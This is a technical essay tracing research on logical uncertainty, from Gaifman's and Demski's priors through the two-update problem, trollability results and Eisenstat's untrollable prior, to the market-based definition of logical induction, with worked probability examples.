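In 2004 Haim Gaifman, who had defined coherence for statements of first-order logic in 1964, proposed a way to assign probabilities to statements of pure arithmetic when an agent's capacity for deduction is limited. His method requires coherence only within a limited set of sentences. An agent might want such probabilities when judging, for example, whether a number of about 100 digits is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so 1/230 is a sensible starting value. If the agent notices that the number is odd, the probability doubles to 1/115, and if it then finds that 3 does not divide the number, the probability rises to about 1/77. If it finds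 that 7 does divide the number, the probability falls to 0. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, continue this line of work with a logical framework in which an agent with limited resources approximates probabilistic reasoning.

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski gave a procedure that assigns a probability to every statement. It draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the resulting theory. No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so an agent can only approximate these probabilities. It can search for contradictions in the background and discard any sample in which it finds one.

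One weakness of Demski's procedure is that it treats PA's infinitely many induction axioms as independent. As Soares explains, the probability that all of them hold is therefore zero, so the agent cannot condition on PA. For example, if each axiom had a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the first 100 would all hold with a probability of about 0.00003. A modified version draws programs that print lists of sentences, which gives some infinite sets of axioms a positive probability.

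Demski's procedure also learns little from patterns. Even if an agent proves that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have some property, it will still assign about 0.5 to an awkwardly defined number having it. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that its researchers could make probabilities respect known logical relations, or make them respect observed patterns such as the frequencies of digits in π, but found it difficult to do both at once. (Logical inductors, from *Logical Induction* (2016), do both.)

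Paul Christiano's 2014 MIRI report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, proposed an algorithm meant to run in a reasonable time. The algorithm relaxes logical consistency but tries to let the agent still make useful inferences and update correctly on evidence. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so an agent can take a calculator's display as evidence about a product it has not worked out.

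An agent that doesn't know which chute the ball will come out of has to consider both possibilities, even though one is logically impossible. This history led Soares and Fallenstein to ask what exactly a logically impossible possibility is, and how an agent should spread its initial probabilities over such possibilities. They thought no satisfactory theory yet answered either question.

### A system that knows its own probabilities

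An agent that has to judge its own reasoning also needs beliefs about its own probabilities, and these can lead to paradox. Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a way to avoid this problem, developed by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language can contain its own probability function if the system knows the function's values only to within a margin, which can be as small as we like but never zero. If the system assigns a claim a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that this probability lies strictly between a and b.

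Consider a sentence G that states "the probability of G is below 0.3". If the system assigned G a probability of 0.2, it would be certain that this probability was below 0.3. It would then be certain of G, and the probability would have to be 1. If it assigned 0.4, it would be certain that G was false, and the probability would have to be 0. The only value left is exactly 0.3. A system that knew this exactly would again be certain that G was false. But this system knows only that the value lies between 0.299 and 0.301, between 0.29999 and 0.30001, and so on. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the value is slightly below 0.3, and a 70 per cent chance that it isn't. (This concerns an agent's beliefs about its present probabilities, whereas van Fraassen's reflection principle concerns later ones.)

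Armstrong's 2013 argument about the Löbian obstacle concerns a system of this kind. The direct counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that if such a system can prove "if I assign S a probability of at least 0.9, then S is true", it can prove S. Armstrong refuted this by letting S be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The system can prove that it gives "0 = 1 is false" a probability above 0.9, and that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that it assigns 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. An if-statement whose condition is false is true, so the system can prove "if I assign 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1". But it cannot prove 0 = 1 unless it is inconsistent. This argument does not work for PA, because if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1.

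The usual proof of Löb's theorem also breaks down when probability replaces provability. The proof relies on the fact that if PA proves S, it can also prove that it proves S. But a system that assigns S a probability of at least 0.9 can be certain only that it assigns more than some lower figure, such as 0.89 or 0.899, and the proof needs the bound of 0.9 itself.

The proof of the 2013 result uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but it gives no way to compute them, so an agent cannot yet use them.

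### What learning an implication does

Suppose an agent updates on theorems by conditioning. Many theorems have the form "x implies y", which in logic is false only when x is true and y is false. Learning such a theorem therefore excludes only cases where x is true, so the agent's belief in x cannot rise.

To calculate the fall, let a be P(x and y) and b be P(x and not-y). Beforehand, P(x) = a + b. Afterwards, P(x given x implies y) = a/(1 − b). The difference is

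P(x) − P(x given x implies y) = b(1 − a − b)/(1 − b).

Here b is a probability, and 1 − a − b is the probability of not-x, so the difference cannot be negative. It is zero only if the agent was already certain of the implication or of x. With P(x and y) = 0.3 and P(x and not-y) = 0.2, belief in x falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

The fall is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The agent gave the implication a probability of 0.8, and if it had turned out false, x would have been certain. The expected probability of x was therefore 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, the same as before the proof. If the agent then proves y, and P(not-x and y) is 0.1, its belief in x rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

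A student of mathematics may go through this on learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Suppose the student is 90 per cent sure of the axiom and thinks that, even if it holds, there is only a one in ten chance that the ball can be doubled this way. Then a is 0.09 and b is 0.81, and after seeing the proof the student should lower the axiom's probability to 0.09/0.19, about 0.47, despite having found no error in it. If the student had thought the chance was one in two, the probability would drop only to about 0.82.

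Philosophers disagree about whether learning a conditional should always have this effect. McNamara (2024) finds that the effect "just looks wrong", and cites a case from Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn. Harry sees Sue buying a skiing outfit and wonders why, then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her on a skiing holiday. Surely Harry should now think it more likely that she passed. In 2005, Richard Bradley proposed an alternative rule that changes the probability of y given x but leaves the probability of x unchanged. In the numerical example, the probability of x would stay at 0.5.

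The ski trip example is a weak objection to the calculation for theorems. Harry learns about a promise that would explain the outfit, not only that Sue either failed or is going skiing. Garber's scientist likewise learns that the theory entails the evidence, having already accepted the weaker claim that the theory is false or the evidence is true. But the agent must condition on everything it has learned, so the calculation above leaves something out if the agent learns more from finding a proof than the theorem itself.

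### The dilemma of the two updates

In most of the early models, an agent conditions on observations but uses another procedure when it proves a theorem, usually recomputing its probabilities with the theorem as a new constraint. The two methods can give different results. *The two-update problem, part 3* notes that in the modified version of Demski's procedure, adding a statement as an axiom is quite different from conditioning on it.

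A small example of random sampling shows the difference between conditioning on a sentence and adding it as an axiom. Suppose the only sentences are x, not-x, y and not-y, and the agent draws them with equal probability, keeping each one that is consistent with those it has already kept. All four combinations of x and y are then equally likely. Conditioning on "x implies y" removes one combination, and x is true in one of the remaining three, so the probability of x is 1/3. Now suppose the agent instead adds "x implies y" as an axiom and samples again. If it draws x first, x is true. If it draws not-x or not-y first, x is false. If it draws y first, x is true with probability 1/2. The probability of x is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8.

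A bookmaker who can predict the change can exploit it with bets placed at different times, as in van Fraassen's argument for reflection. Philosophers call such a series of bets a diachronic Dutch book. The agent will sell, for $32, a ticket that pays $96 if x is true, with the sale void if the implication fails. If the implication holds, the agent will value the ticket at 3/8 of $96 and buy it back for $36. By adding a side bet on the implication, the bookmaker can make the agent lose $3 whether or not the implication holds. Bradley's rule would let a bookmaker exploit the agent in a similar way, since it keeps the probability of x at 1/2.

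The problem arises even without a bookmaker. By the agent's present probabilities, its later self will overpay by $4 for such tickets in three cases out of four, so it would pay up to $3 to replace its recomputing procedure with conditioning. Demski (2016), in *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, concludes more generally that an agent that notices it will predictably depart from conditioning will tend to modify itself to prevent this. It would discard any special machinery its designers had given it for reasoning about mathematics. Scott Garrabrant calls this the two-update problem for decision theory.

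The agent's present view may not deserve this authority, since the agent will have thought more by the time it moves from 1/3 to 3/8. But if it can already foresee the 3/8, it should assign that probability now. The trap works only if someone can predict the direction of the change, and for a long calculation perhaps nobody can.

Agents may even prefer not to learn mathematics. In an example by Vladimir Slepnev, a reliable predictor commits to a policy and then computes the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is 1, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0. An agent that hasn't computed the digit expects to gain $4,950 on average from being willing to pay. But if it learns that the digit is 0 and decides using that knowledge, it will refuse. Before computing the digit, the agent therefore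 doesn't want to become one that decides by its latest mathematical beliefs. This problem arises even if the agent conditions on what it proves, and Demski treats it as a separate reason for judging policies by the agent's initial probabilities.

The other solution to the two-update problem is to treat every change as conditioning. The theorem in *Superconditioning* allows this whenever the present probabilities are the right average of the later ones, which the 3/8 procedure does not ensure. An agent that learns theorems by conditioning must begin with probabilities for impossible worlds where those theorems are false, such as worlds where 637 is not a multiple of 49. It rules these worlds out one by one as it finds proofs.

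Such initial probabilities are hard to design. The simplest choice is to toss a fair coin for the truth of each basic sentence. Another is the Solomonoff distribution, which reads the truth values from the output of a randomly chosen program. *The two-update problem, part 3* reports that neither remains well defined when conditioned on the whole of logic, because the consistent worlds together have probability zero. A proposed repair uses programs that can correct earlier outputs a limited number of times. This gives logic a positive probability, but its inventors did not know whether the probabilities could still be approximated after conditioning on it. Demski considers abandoning rich logical languages, since there are always more consequences to derive, though he expects logic to remain a good target for rational belief.

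### Conditioning on provability

In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski proposes that an agent that finds a proof of x should condition on "x is provable" instead of on x. The two can give different results. Suppose x holds in 50 of 100 equally likely worlds and is provable in 30 of them. Another claim, z, holds in 27 of those 30 and in 3 of the 20 where x holds but is not provable. Conditioning on x gives z a probability of 0.6, whereas conditioning on "x is provable" gives 0.9. An agent whose plans assume that it will learn of x through proofs will not want its later self to move to 0.6.

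The proposal also treats all sources of proof alike. Christiano had found what he called a paradox of ignorance, in which a theorem affects an agent differently depending on whether the agent proves it or learns it from an outside theorem prover. Under Demski's rule, the agent conditions on the same claim in both cases.

For this to work, x must become certain once the agent conditions on "x is provable". Demski proves that some computable probabilities have this property and also obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The construction again picks sentences at random and keeps those consistent with the earlier ones, but it tests consistency only by GLS, a logic of those three words and "is provable in PA". Unlike a search for contradictions in PA, this test always finishes. GLS contains the principle "if x is provable, then x", so the procedure never keeps both "x is provable" and not-x.

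PA cannot prove that principle for every x, because of Löb's theorem. The agent avoids this difficulty by reasoning about PA from a stronger position, as people do when they assume that PA is consistent. It trusts proofs in PA, but this doesn't show that its own reasoning is sound.

Demski lists several limitations. The agent should lose some confidence in x after a long and fruitless search for a proof, but the construction does not ensure this. Ensuring it would require handling claims such as "x has a proof of at most a million symbols". *Naturalistic Logical Updates* also does not show that the agent's probabilities converge as it learns more theorems. Demski later proved that they need not, because a person who chooses the order of the proofs can keep driving the probabilities up and down.

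*Questioning GLS-Coherence* also withdraws part of the motivation. An agent that plans ahead needs to know what to believe if its later self has a proof of x. This differs from x being provable, because nobody may ever find the proof of a provable theorem, and which proofs the agent sees depends on where it looks and who shows them to it.

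## How a chosen order of true proofs can mislead, 2016 to 2020

Someone who chooses which theorems to show an agent can push its belief in an unsettled claim as high or as low as they like, without ever showing it anything false. Demski proved this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) for agents that condition on a theorem's provability. The post also contains a simpler proof, due mainly to Garrabrant, for agents that condition on the theorem itself. Demski calls the person who picks the proofs a troll, and an agent is trollable if a troll can move its beliefs in this way. (Some lists of forum posts date this one to January 2018, but its sequel is dated 20 May 2016, and MIRI listed it as new in a newsletter that June.)

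The simpler proof assumes that a program computes the agent's probabilities and that they obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It also assumes that the agent gives every theorem of PA a probability above zero, since it could not condition on a theorem with probability zero.

The proof begins with the fact that no program that always finishes can answer yes to every theorem of PA and no to every sentence that PA refutes, whatever it answers to the sentences that PA leaves open. If such a program existed, we could write a sentence D stating that the program answers no to D. If the program answers no, D is true and PA can prove it by tracing the program's run, so the answer should have been yes. If the program answers yes, D is false and PA can refute it in the same way, so the answer should have been no.

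Now take any claim x that the agent neither fully believes nor fully rejects. Consider a program that answers yes to a sentence whenever the agent's probability for it, given x, is above 1/2. This program must go wrong somewhere. If it answers no to a theorem t, then P(t given x) is at most 1/2. If it answers yes to a sentence that PA refutes, then the negation of that sentence is a theorem, and its probability given x is below 1/2. So there is always a theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2. The troll does not even have to search for it, because D or its negation will do. (If the agent can only approximate its probabilities, the same argument works with a figure slightly above 1/2.)

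The troll then shows the agent "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, but the agent doesn't know that t is. As before, learning an implication excludes only cases where x is true. Here it excludes at least half of them, so the odds on x fall by at least half. The agent's new probabilities meet the same assumptions as the old ones, so the troll can repeat this with another theorem. After ten steps, even odds on x fall to 1 to 1,024 or lower, a probability below 0.001.

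To raise the agent's belief in x, the troll uses the same trick on not-x. It finds a theorem t that has a probability of at most 1/2 given not-x, and shows the agent "not-x implies t". Each such step at least doubles the odds on x. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the 87,653rd digit of π being a 7. Ten steps upwards raise this above 0.99, and ten steps downwards lower it to about 0.0001 or less, whatever the digit is.

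Computing the digit would stop the troll. But if PA neither proves nor refutes x, the troll can keep moving the agent's belief in x from below 0.001 to above 0.999 and back forever.

A commenter on the post asks whether the belief would stay within some narrower range if the agent's theorem prover always followed a proof of "x implies y" with a proof of "not-x implies y". Together the two implications amount to y, so their effects on x should partly cancel. But the troll can defeat this by choosing "x implies t" as y. Then "x implies y" is equivalent to "x implies t" and has the same effect on the belief in x, while "not-x implies y" is true by the meaning of "implies" and adds nothing.

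Conditioning on "x is provable" only changes when the trick works. The troll can then lower the agent's belief in x as long as the agent is unsure whether PA refutes x, and raise it as long as the agent is unsure whether PA proves x. An agent certain that PA neither proves nor refutes x would be safe from both. But Demski shows that for some sentences the agent never becomes certain about either question.

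Few agents will ever meet a mathematician who tries to mislead them. Demski was more concerned that an agent's own theorem prover might happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

### Why conservation of expected evidence does not prevent this

The agent conditions correctly at every step, so its current probability for a statement always equals the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. It therefore gives a belief of 0.001 only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 0.999. The troll can still make this happen every time by showing the agent theorems that the agent considered very unlikely to all be true.

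Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for x, and each step halves or doubles the odds. After ten steps downwards, the surviving cases of x have 1/2,048 of the original probability, and not-x still has its 1/2. To bring the odds up to 1,024 to 1 in favour of x, the troll needs twenty steps upwards, which reduce the probability of not-x to 1/1,024 of the probability remaining on x. The surviving cases of x and not-x together now have about 1/2,000 of the original probability, which is the chance the agent initially gave to all thirty theorems being true. Each further swing divides that figure by another 1,024.

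In general, let t₁, t₂ and so on be the theorems the agent learns, and let q be the probability it gave at the start to all of them being true. After n theorems, its belief in x is

P(x and t₁ and … and tₙ) / P(t₁ and … and tₙ).

As n grows, the ratio's numerator and denominator never rise and never fall below zero, so each approaches a limit. If q is positive, the denominator approaches q, so the ratio also approaches a limit. The agent's belief can therefore swing for ever only if q is zero.

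No computable agent can give all the theorems of PA together a positive probability, which would be the obvious remedy. Suppose an agent gave them probability q. After it had learned some finite number of theorems, their joint probability would be at most q/0.9. Given these, the agent would assign every other theorem of PA a probability of at least 0.9, and every sentence that PA refutes a probability of at most 0.1. A program with those first theorems built in could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

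Conservation of expected evidence guarantees that an agent's beliefs converge, except in a set of cases that the agent gives a total probability of zero. For a computable agent that learns mathematics by conditioning on theorems, the actual truths of arithmetic are in that set.

### Predicting the troll

The agent might try to anticipate the troll, because if it is nearly certain that the next theorem will be "x implies t", its belief in x hardly changes when the theorem arrives. Demski had suggested, without much hope, that an agent with more computing power than the troll might be safe. But the sequel shows that even a simple, completely predictable troll can succeed.

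This troll goes through all the theorems of PA in a fixed order, y₁, y₂ and so on, and shows the agent "x implies y₁", then "x implies y₂", and so on. It doesn't need to know anything about the agent. Each step multiplies the odds on x by the probability the agent gives to the next theorem, given x and everything shown so far. The product of these factors is the probability, given x, that all the theorems of PA are true. For a computable agent that probability is zero, so the odds on x shrink towards zero.

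The odds on x can approach zero even if the agent predicts each step better than the last. Suppose the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. By the 999th step the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of what comes next, but the odds on x have fallen to a thousandth of their starting value. If the factors were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the odds would never fall by more than half. Demski's result means that, for this sequence of theorems, no computable agent can improve its predictions fast enough to keep the odds from approaching zero.

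The agent can protect itself by proving y before the troll shows it "x implies y", because the implication then adds no new information. But if the agent decides what to prove next by guessing what the troll will show, the troll is still choosing the order. If the agent ignores the troll, it is safe only if its own order of proofs is harmless, and Demski did not know whether any order was harmless.

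The result also conflicts with Demski's argument that an agent will tend to modify itself to condition on proofs, because conditioning makes the agent trollable. Demski found this concerning but not yet fatal to the approach, because beliefs might still converge for a broad class of proof orders.

### How the source selects what it reveals

When Demski discussed the theorem with others at MIRI, someone suggested that the agent goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. If someone shows you coloured balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the rest depends on whether they draw the balls at random or choose them by colour. The troll's theorems are filtered evidence, which the Alignment Forum's entry *Filtered evidence* defines as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. According to the entry, such evidence can be very misleading but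 is still useful if considered with care.

The Monty Hall problem shows how much the rule of selection can matter. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host then opens door 3, which has nothing behind it. What is the probability that the prize is behind door 2?

The table covers 300 hypothetical games in which the contestant picks door 1 and the prize is behind each door 100 times. For each of four hosts, it shows the number of games in which the host opens door 3 and finds it empty.

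| How the host chooses a door | Prize behind door 1 | Prize behind door 2 | Probability of door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random, even if the prize is there | 50 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Never reveals the prize, and chooses at random if both doors are empty | 50 | 100 | 2/3 |
| Never reveals the prize, and opens door 3 whenever it is empty | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the prize, then chooses at random | 50 | 0 | 0 |

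The contestant sees the same thing in every case. Someone who conditions only on "door 3 is empty" always gets 1/2, which is too low for the second host and too high for the fourth. To get the right answer, the contestant must condition on "the host opened door 3", which requires knowing how the host chooses. The verifier in the coin case made the same kind of mistake by ignoring that the suggester had selected the action.

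An agent that predicts the troll can still be misled for a similar reason. It can be sure which theorem will come next and still condition only on that theorem, when it should condition on the fact that the troll showed it. In 2016, Demski accepted the point about sources but had not found a good way to model them.

### Eisenstat's prior

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat found one, which Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The agent starts with a fixed probability distribution, μ, that gives every sentence a positive chance of being drawn. It imagines a source that draws sentences from μ one at a time, discards any that contradict those already announced by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and announces the rest.

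Demski's 2012 procedure, restricted to this simple logic, draws sentences in the same way. Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which the agent will hear the sentences. If the fifth sentence it hears is t, the agent conditions on "the fifth announcement is t", not merely on t. A computer can calculate the resulting probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time.

Suppose the source can draw only x, not-x, y, not-y and "x implies y", each with probability 1/5. If it first announces "x implies y", the agent considers how the later draws might go and assigns x a probability of 3/8. The earlier example, which added the implication as an axiom and sampled again, gave the same figure. Eisenstat's agent does this recomputation by conditioning on the announcement. The probability of x becomes 1 if the first announcement is x, 0 if it is not-x, 1/2 if it is y and 1/3 if it is not-y.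 Before any announcement, it is the average of all five values, or about 0.44. Conservation of expected evidence therefore holds, and a bookmaker who knows the procedure cannot use the change to exploit the agent.

No troll can push this agent's beliefs arbitrarily far. While x remains unsettled, the next announcement is x with probability at least μ(x), so the agent's belief in x never falls below μ(x). Similarly, it never rises above 1 − μ(not-x).

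Suppose the source has announced that x implies each of ten other claims. Suppose also that only x, the ten claims and the negations of all eleven matter from now on, and that each is equally likely to be drawn. The agent's probability for x is then about 0.09. If an agent had instead treated the eleven claims as independent tosses of a fair coin and conditioned on the implications themselves, its probability for x would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/1,025.

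The agent's beliefs also converge, whatever order the troll chooses. Suppose μ(x) is 0.001. Some finite set of sentences includes x and is large enough that each draw has a probability of at most 0.00001 of falling outside it. The source is then at least 100 times as likely to draw x as to draw a sentence outside the set, so the chance that it draws an outside sentence before x is at most about 1 per cent. x is settled by the time the source draws it, because the source then either announces x or discards it as contradicting earlier announcements. So with a probability of about 99 per cent, x is settled using only sentences in the set.

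A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth and falsehood, so after some date the announcements will have ruled out all the combinations they ever will. From then on, a new theorem can affect x only through sentences outside the set, so the agent's belief in x stays within about 0.01 of a fixed value. We can make this margin as small as we like by choosing a large enough set.

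The belief approaches a value that depends only on which sentences the source eventually announces, not on their order. If the source announces every theorem of PA, the agent's probabilities approach a distribution that is coherent with PA. No program can compute such a distribution, so no program can reliably compute how close the agent's probabilities are to their limit.

The agent has a model of its source, as the objection at MIRI required, and its protection comes from that model. But the model is false, and the agent cannot learn this. Even after a thousand announcements that a troll has picked to count against x, the agent expects the next one to be a random draw from μ. It also expects the source to settle every sentence eventually, although a source that announces only theorems of PA never will.

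### How much protection the prior gives

The main objection to Eisenstat's prior is that it usefully protects few sentences. The values of μ add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 sentences can have a value of 0.001 or higher. For any other sentence, the guarantee allows the agent's belief to fall below 0.001. Whatever margin we choose, the agent's belief in all but finitely many sentences could still come within that margin of both 0 and 1 before it settles.

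In the example of the ten implications, the result depends heavily on μ. If the source is 100 times as likely to draw each of the ten claims, or its negation, as to draw x or not-x, the agent's probability for x falls to about 0.0016 instead of 0.09. This is not much better than conditioning on the implications themselves. A complicated conjecture with many short, unproved consequences could lose probability in the same way.

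The choice of which sentences to protect also seems arbitrary. A statement about all numbers has one instance for each number, and a mathematician may have no reason to treat these instances differently. But μ can give only finitely many of them a value above any fixed level.

The prior's beliefs still come from a definite probability distribution, and each belief converges even if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence it concerns. This is an improvement on beliefs that swing for ever. But a bounded agent has to act on its current beliefs, and convergence doesn't limit how long a belief can stay misleading.

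*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) looks for a version of Eisenstat's prior with a more realistic source. This source would sample programs that print lists of sentences, as in the modified form of Demski's 2012 procedure, instead of sampling one sentence at a time.

### Listening to an honest speaker

In March 2020 Demski showed that there is a general limit on how well a computable agent can take the source of its information into account. The argument concerns a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another, and it assumes the following about the listener.

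- The listener is open-minded about the speaker. It gives a positive probability to each of a wide range of programs that the speaker might be following, including one that lists the theorems of PA.
- The listener regards the speaker as honest. The speaker may choose which truths to mention, but given that the speaker claims X, the listener is certain of X.
- The listener is minimally consistent, which means that its probabilities for a claim and the claim's negation never add up to more than 1.

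If the listener also updates by conditioning, no program can compute its probabilities.

Suppose the speaker is in fact listing the theorems of PA, and the listener gave this some probability at the start. As the claims match the list, they rule out more and more of the alternatives, and after a finite number of claims the listener is at least 90 per cent sure that the speaker will keep to the list for ever. Every theorem of PA is on the list, so for each theorem the listener is at least 90 per cent sure that the speaker will eventually claim it. Since the listener regards the speaker as honest, it must already be at least 90 per cent sure that the theorem is true.

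If PA refutes a sentence, its negation is on the list, so the listener can give the sentence a probability of at most 0.1. A program that computed the listener's probabilities at this point would therefore separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes, which no program can do.

The trouble arises because the listener cannot compute everything that the speaker's honesty implies about claims the speaker has not yet made. The speaker need not be clever or secretive. A short program can produce the list, and the listener may know that program and predict every claim correctly. Demski agreed with a reader's summary that to update perfectly on hearing X, the listener must know why the speaker said X, which in the worst case requires knowing everything the speaker will say in the future. Demski also accepted that the result would challenge an orthodox Bayesian more than someone who had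 followed MIRI's earlier work.

A computable listener has to give up at least one of the assumptions. Eisenstat's agent gives up the first, because it expects its source to settle every sentence and so gives probability zero to a source that lists only the theorems of PA. Attempts to improve on Eisenstat's prior with a richer set of possible sources face the same limit. An agent that is computable, consistent and certain of what it hears cannot give that source positive probability, even though a theorem prover for PA is exactly such a source.

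Dropping the assumption of honesty is more natural with human speakers, who sometimes get things wrong, but the listener must then judge each speaker's reliability along with the claims. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023), a response to Demski's argument, describes two opposing camps of news sources, where the reader doesn't know how reliable each source is. Each camp includes reliable sources that accurately report a filtered version of events. A reader persuaded by either camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. If the reader could track every combination of facts and reliabilities, the order in which they read the reports would not matter. But a bounded reader who stores a verdict on each source after reading it may come to trust whichever camp they read first.

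The result does not apply to a listener who needs to consider only a few simple selection rules, such as those of the four Monty Hall hosts, and can work out what each would do. It also leaves open the possibility of an agent that keeps revising its probabilities as it has more time to compute, instead of conditioning.

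## Logical induction: trusting later beliefs without conditioning, from 2016

A logical inductor keeps revising its probabilities as it computes, and it need not do so by conditioning. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI, defines it by a single requirement, stated in terms of a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement is the price at which it must both buy and sell the share. Roughly, the requirement is that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited sum.

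This is weaker than the usual requirement that no bookmaker can be certain of a profit, which no bounded agent can meet.

### The market

A theorem prover releases results day by day. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to assign sensible probabilities to statements long before the prover reaches them.

Traders are programs that place orders each day after seeing all the prices so far, including that day's. The time a trader takes to work out its strategy for day n may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³, which rules out 2ⁿ. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, it may buy more shares the further a price falls below 0.5, but it may not switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5.

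We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems released so far and respects "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but can grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover releases the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 by then and gains 50 cents a day from that day on, without limit.

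A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3, for $5 in all. Once the prover releases "A or B", these shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that such markets exist by giving an algorithm that sets the prices.

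With only one trader, the algorithm looks for prices at which that trader doesn't trade. If the trader buys a share at low prices and sells it at high ones, continuity guarantees a price in between at which it does neither. If it buys at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 1, where buying cannot bring a gain. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once. The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gains never exceed $1.

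The algorithm merges all the efficient traders into one, adding more each day. It includes each trader in several versions, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks the orders of any version that might overspend. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so all the versions together can never lose more than $2. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its versions would make unlimited profits, and so would the merged trader. But the merged trader can never gain more than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

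### A price that rises and falls

An agent might be given a list of statements of the form "the kth digit of π is not a 7", where k grows so fast from one statement to the next that the agent must assign each statement a probability long before anyone could compute the digit. (*Logical Induction* sets k with the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any tower of powers.) If no efficient trader can find a pattern in which statements are true, the agent's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 0.9.

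The price of a statement on this list might start at 0, because the algorithm gives that price to any statement that no trader has yet traded, and then rise to 0.9 and stay there for a long time. If the prover then shows that the digit is odd, the price falls to 0.8, since one of the five remaining digits is a 7. If the prover later computes the digit and it is a 7, the price drops to 0. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted the statement and then had to withdraw it.

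The criterion allows this, because about one in ten of the statements should end this way. But suppose one in five did, and the agent kept pricing new ones at 0.9. A trader could sell a share of each new statement for 90 cents and pay out 80 cents on average. By waiting for earlier statements to be settled before selling more, it could limit its risk while its profits grew without bound. The agent therefore has to lower its price, and it must also adjust if the failures come mostly from every third statement, or from statements whose price rose quickly, because an efficient trader could exploit those patterns too.

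A single reversal, however foolish, does not violate the criterion. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on the 23rd day, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can profit from that mistake only once. The criterion also allows reversals that only a more powerful computer could have predicted. For example, someone who has already computed the digit can sell at 0.9, knowing that the price will fall to 0.

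### Convergence

The price of every statement approaches a limit. If a price instead fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying one share below 0.4 and selling it above 0.6. It would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk. The limit of one share is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on would also profit each time, but its possible losses would be unbounded.

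This trader may buy at 0.4 and be left with a worthless share if the price never recovers. The proof still holds, because it requires only a trader that would make unlimited profits if the price did swing for ever.

The prices converge for any computable order of theorems, and the algorithm calculates each day's prices from the theorems released so far. A troll who looks at the prices before choosing the next theorem therefore cannot keep a belief swinging forever, as it can with an agent that conditions on theorems. The troll may still cause large swings for a long time.

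If the prover eventually releases everything that follows from PA, the limiting probabilities are coherent with PA. Theorems approach 1, refutable statements approach 0, and statements that PA leaves open approach values strictly in between. An open statement's price cannot approach 0, because a trader could then spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1 in total, and no theorem would ever rule out that they all pay out.

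### What the agent expects to believe later

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, and PA can express statements about programs. The agent can therefore price statements about its own later prices, such as "the price of G on day 1,000 will be above 0.7". Together, the prices of such statements give the agent's expectation of G's price on that day.

Take a list of statements G₁, G₂ and so on that an efficient program can write out, and let f(n) be some day after n. (The only condition on f is that computing the date must not itself take too long.) Let Pₙ be the agent's probabilities on day n and Eₙ its expectations. The result that Garrabrant and his co-authors call "no expected net update" is that

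Pₙ(Gₙ) ≈ Eₙ(the price of Gₙ on day f(n)),

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This is conservation of expected evidence for an agent that doesn't condition.

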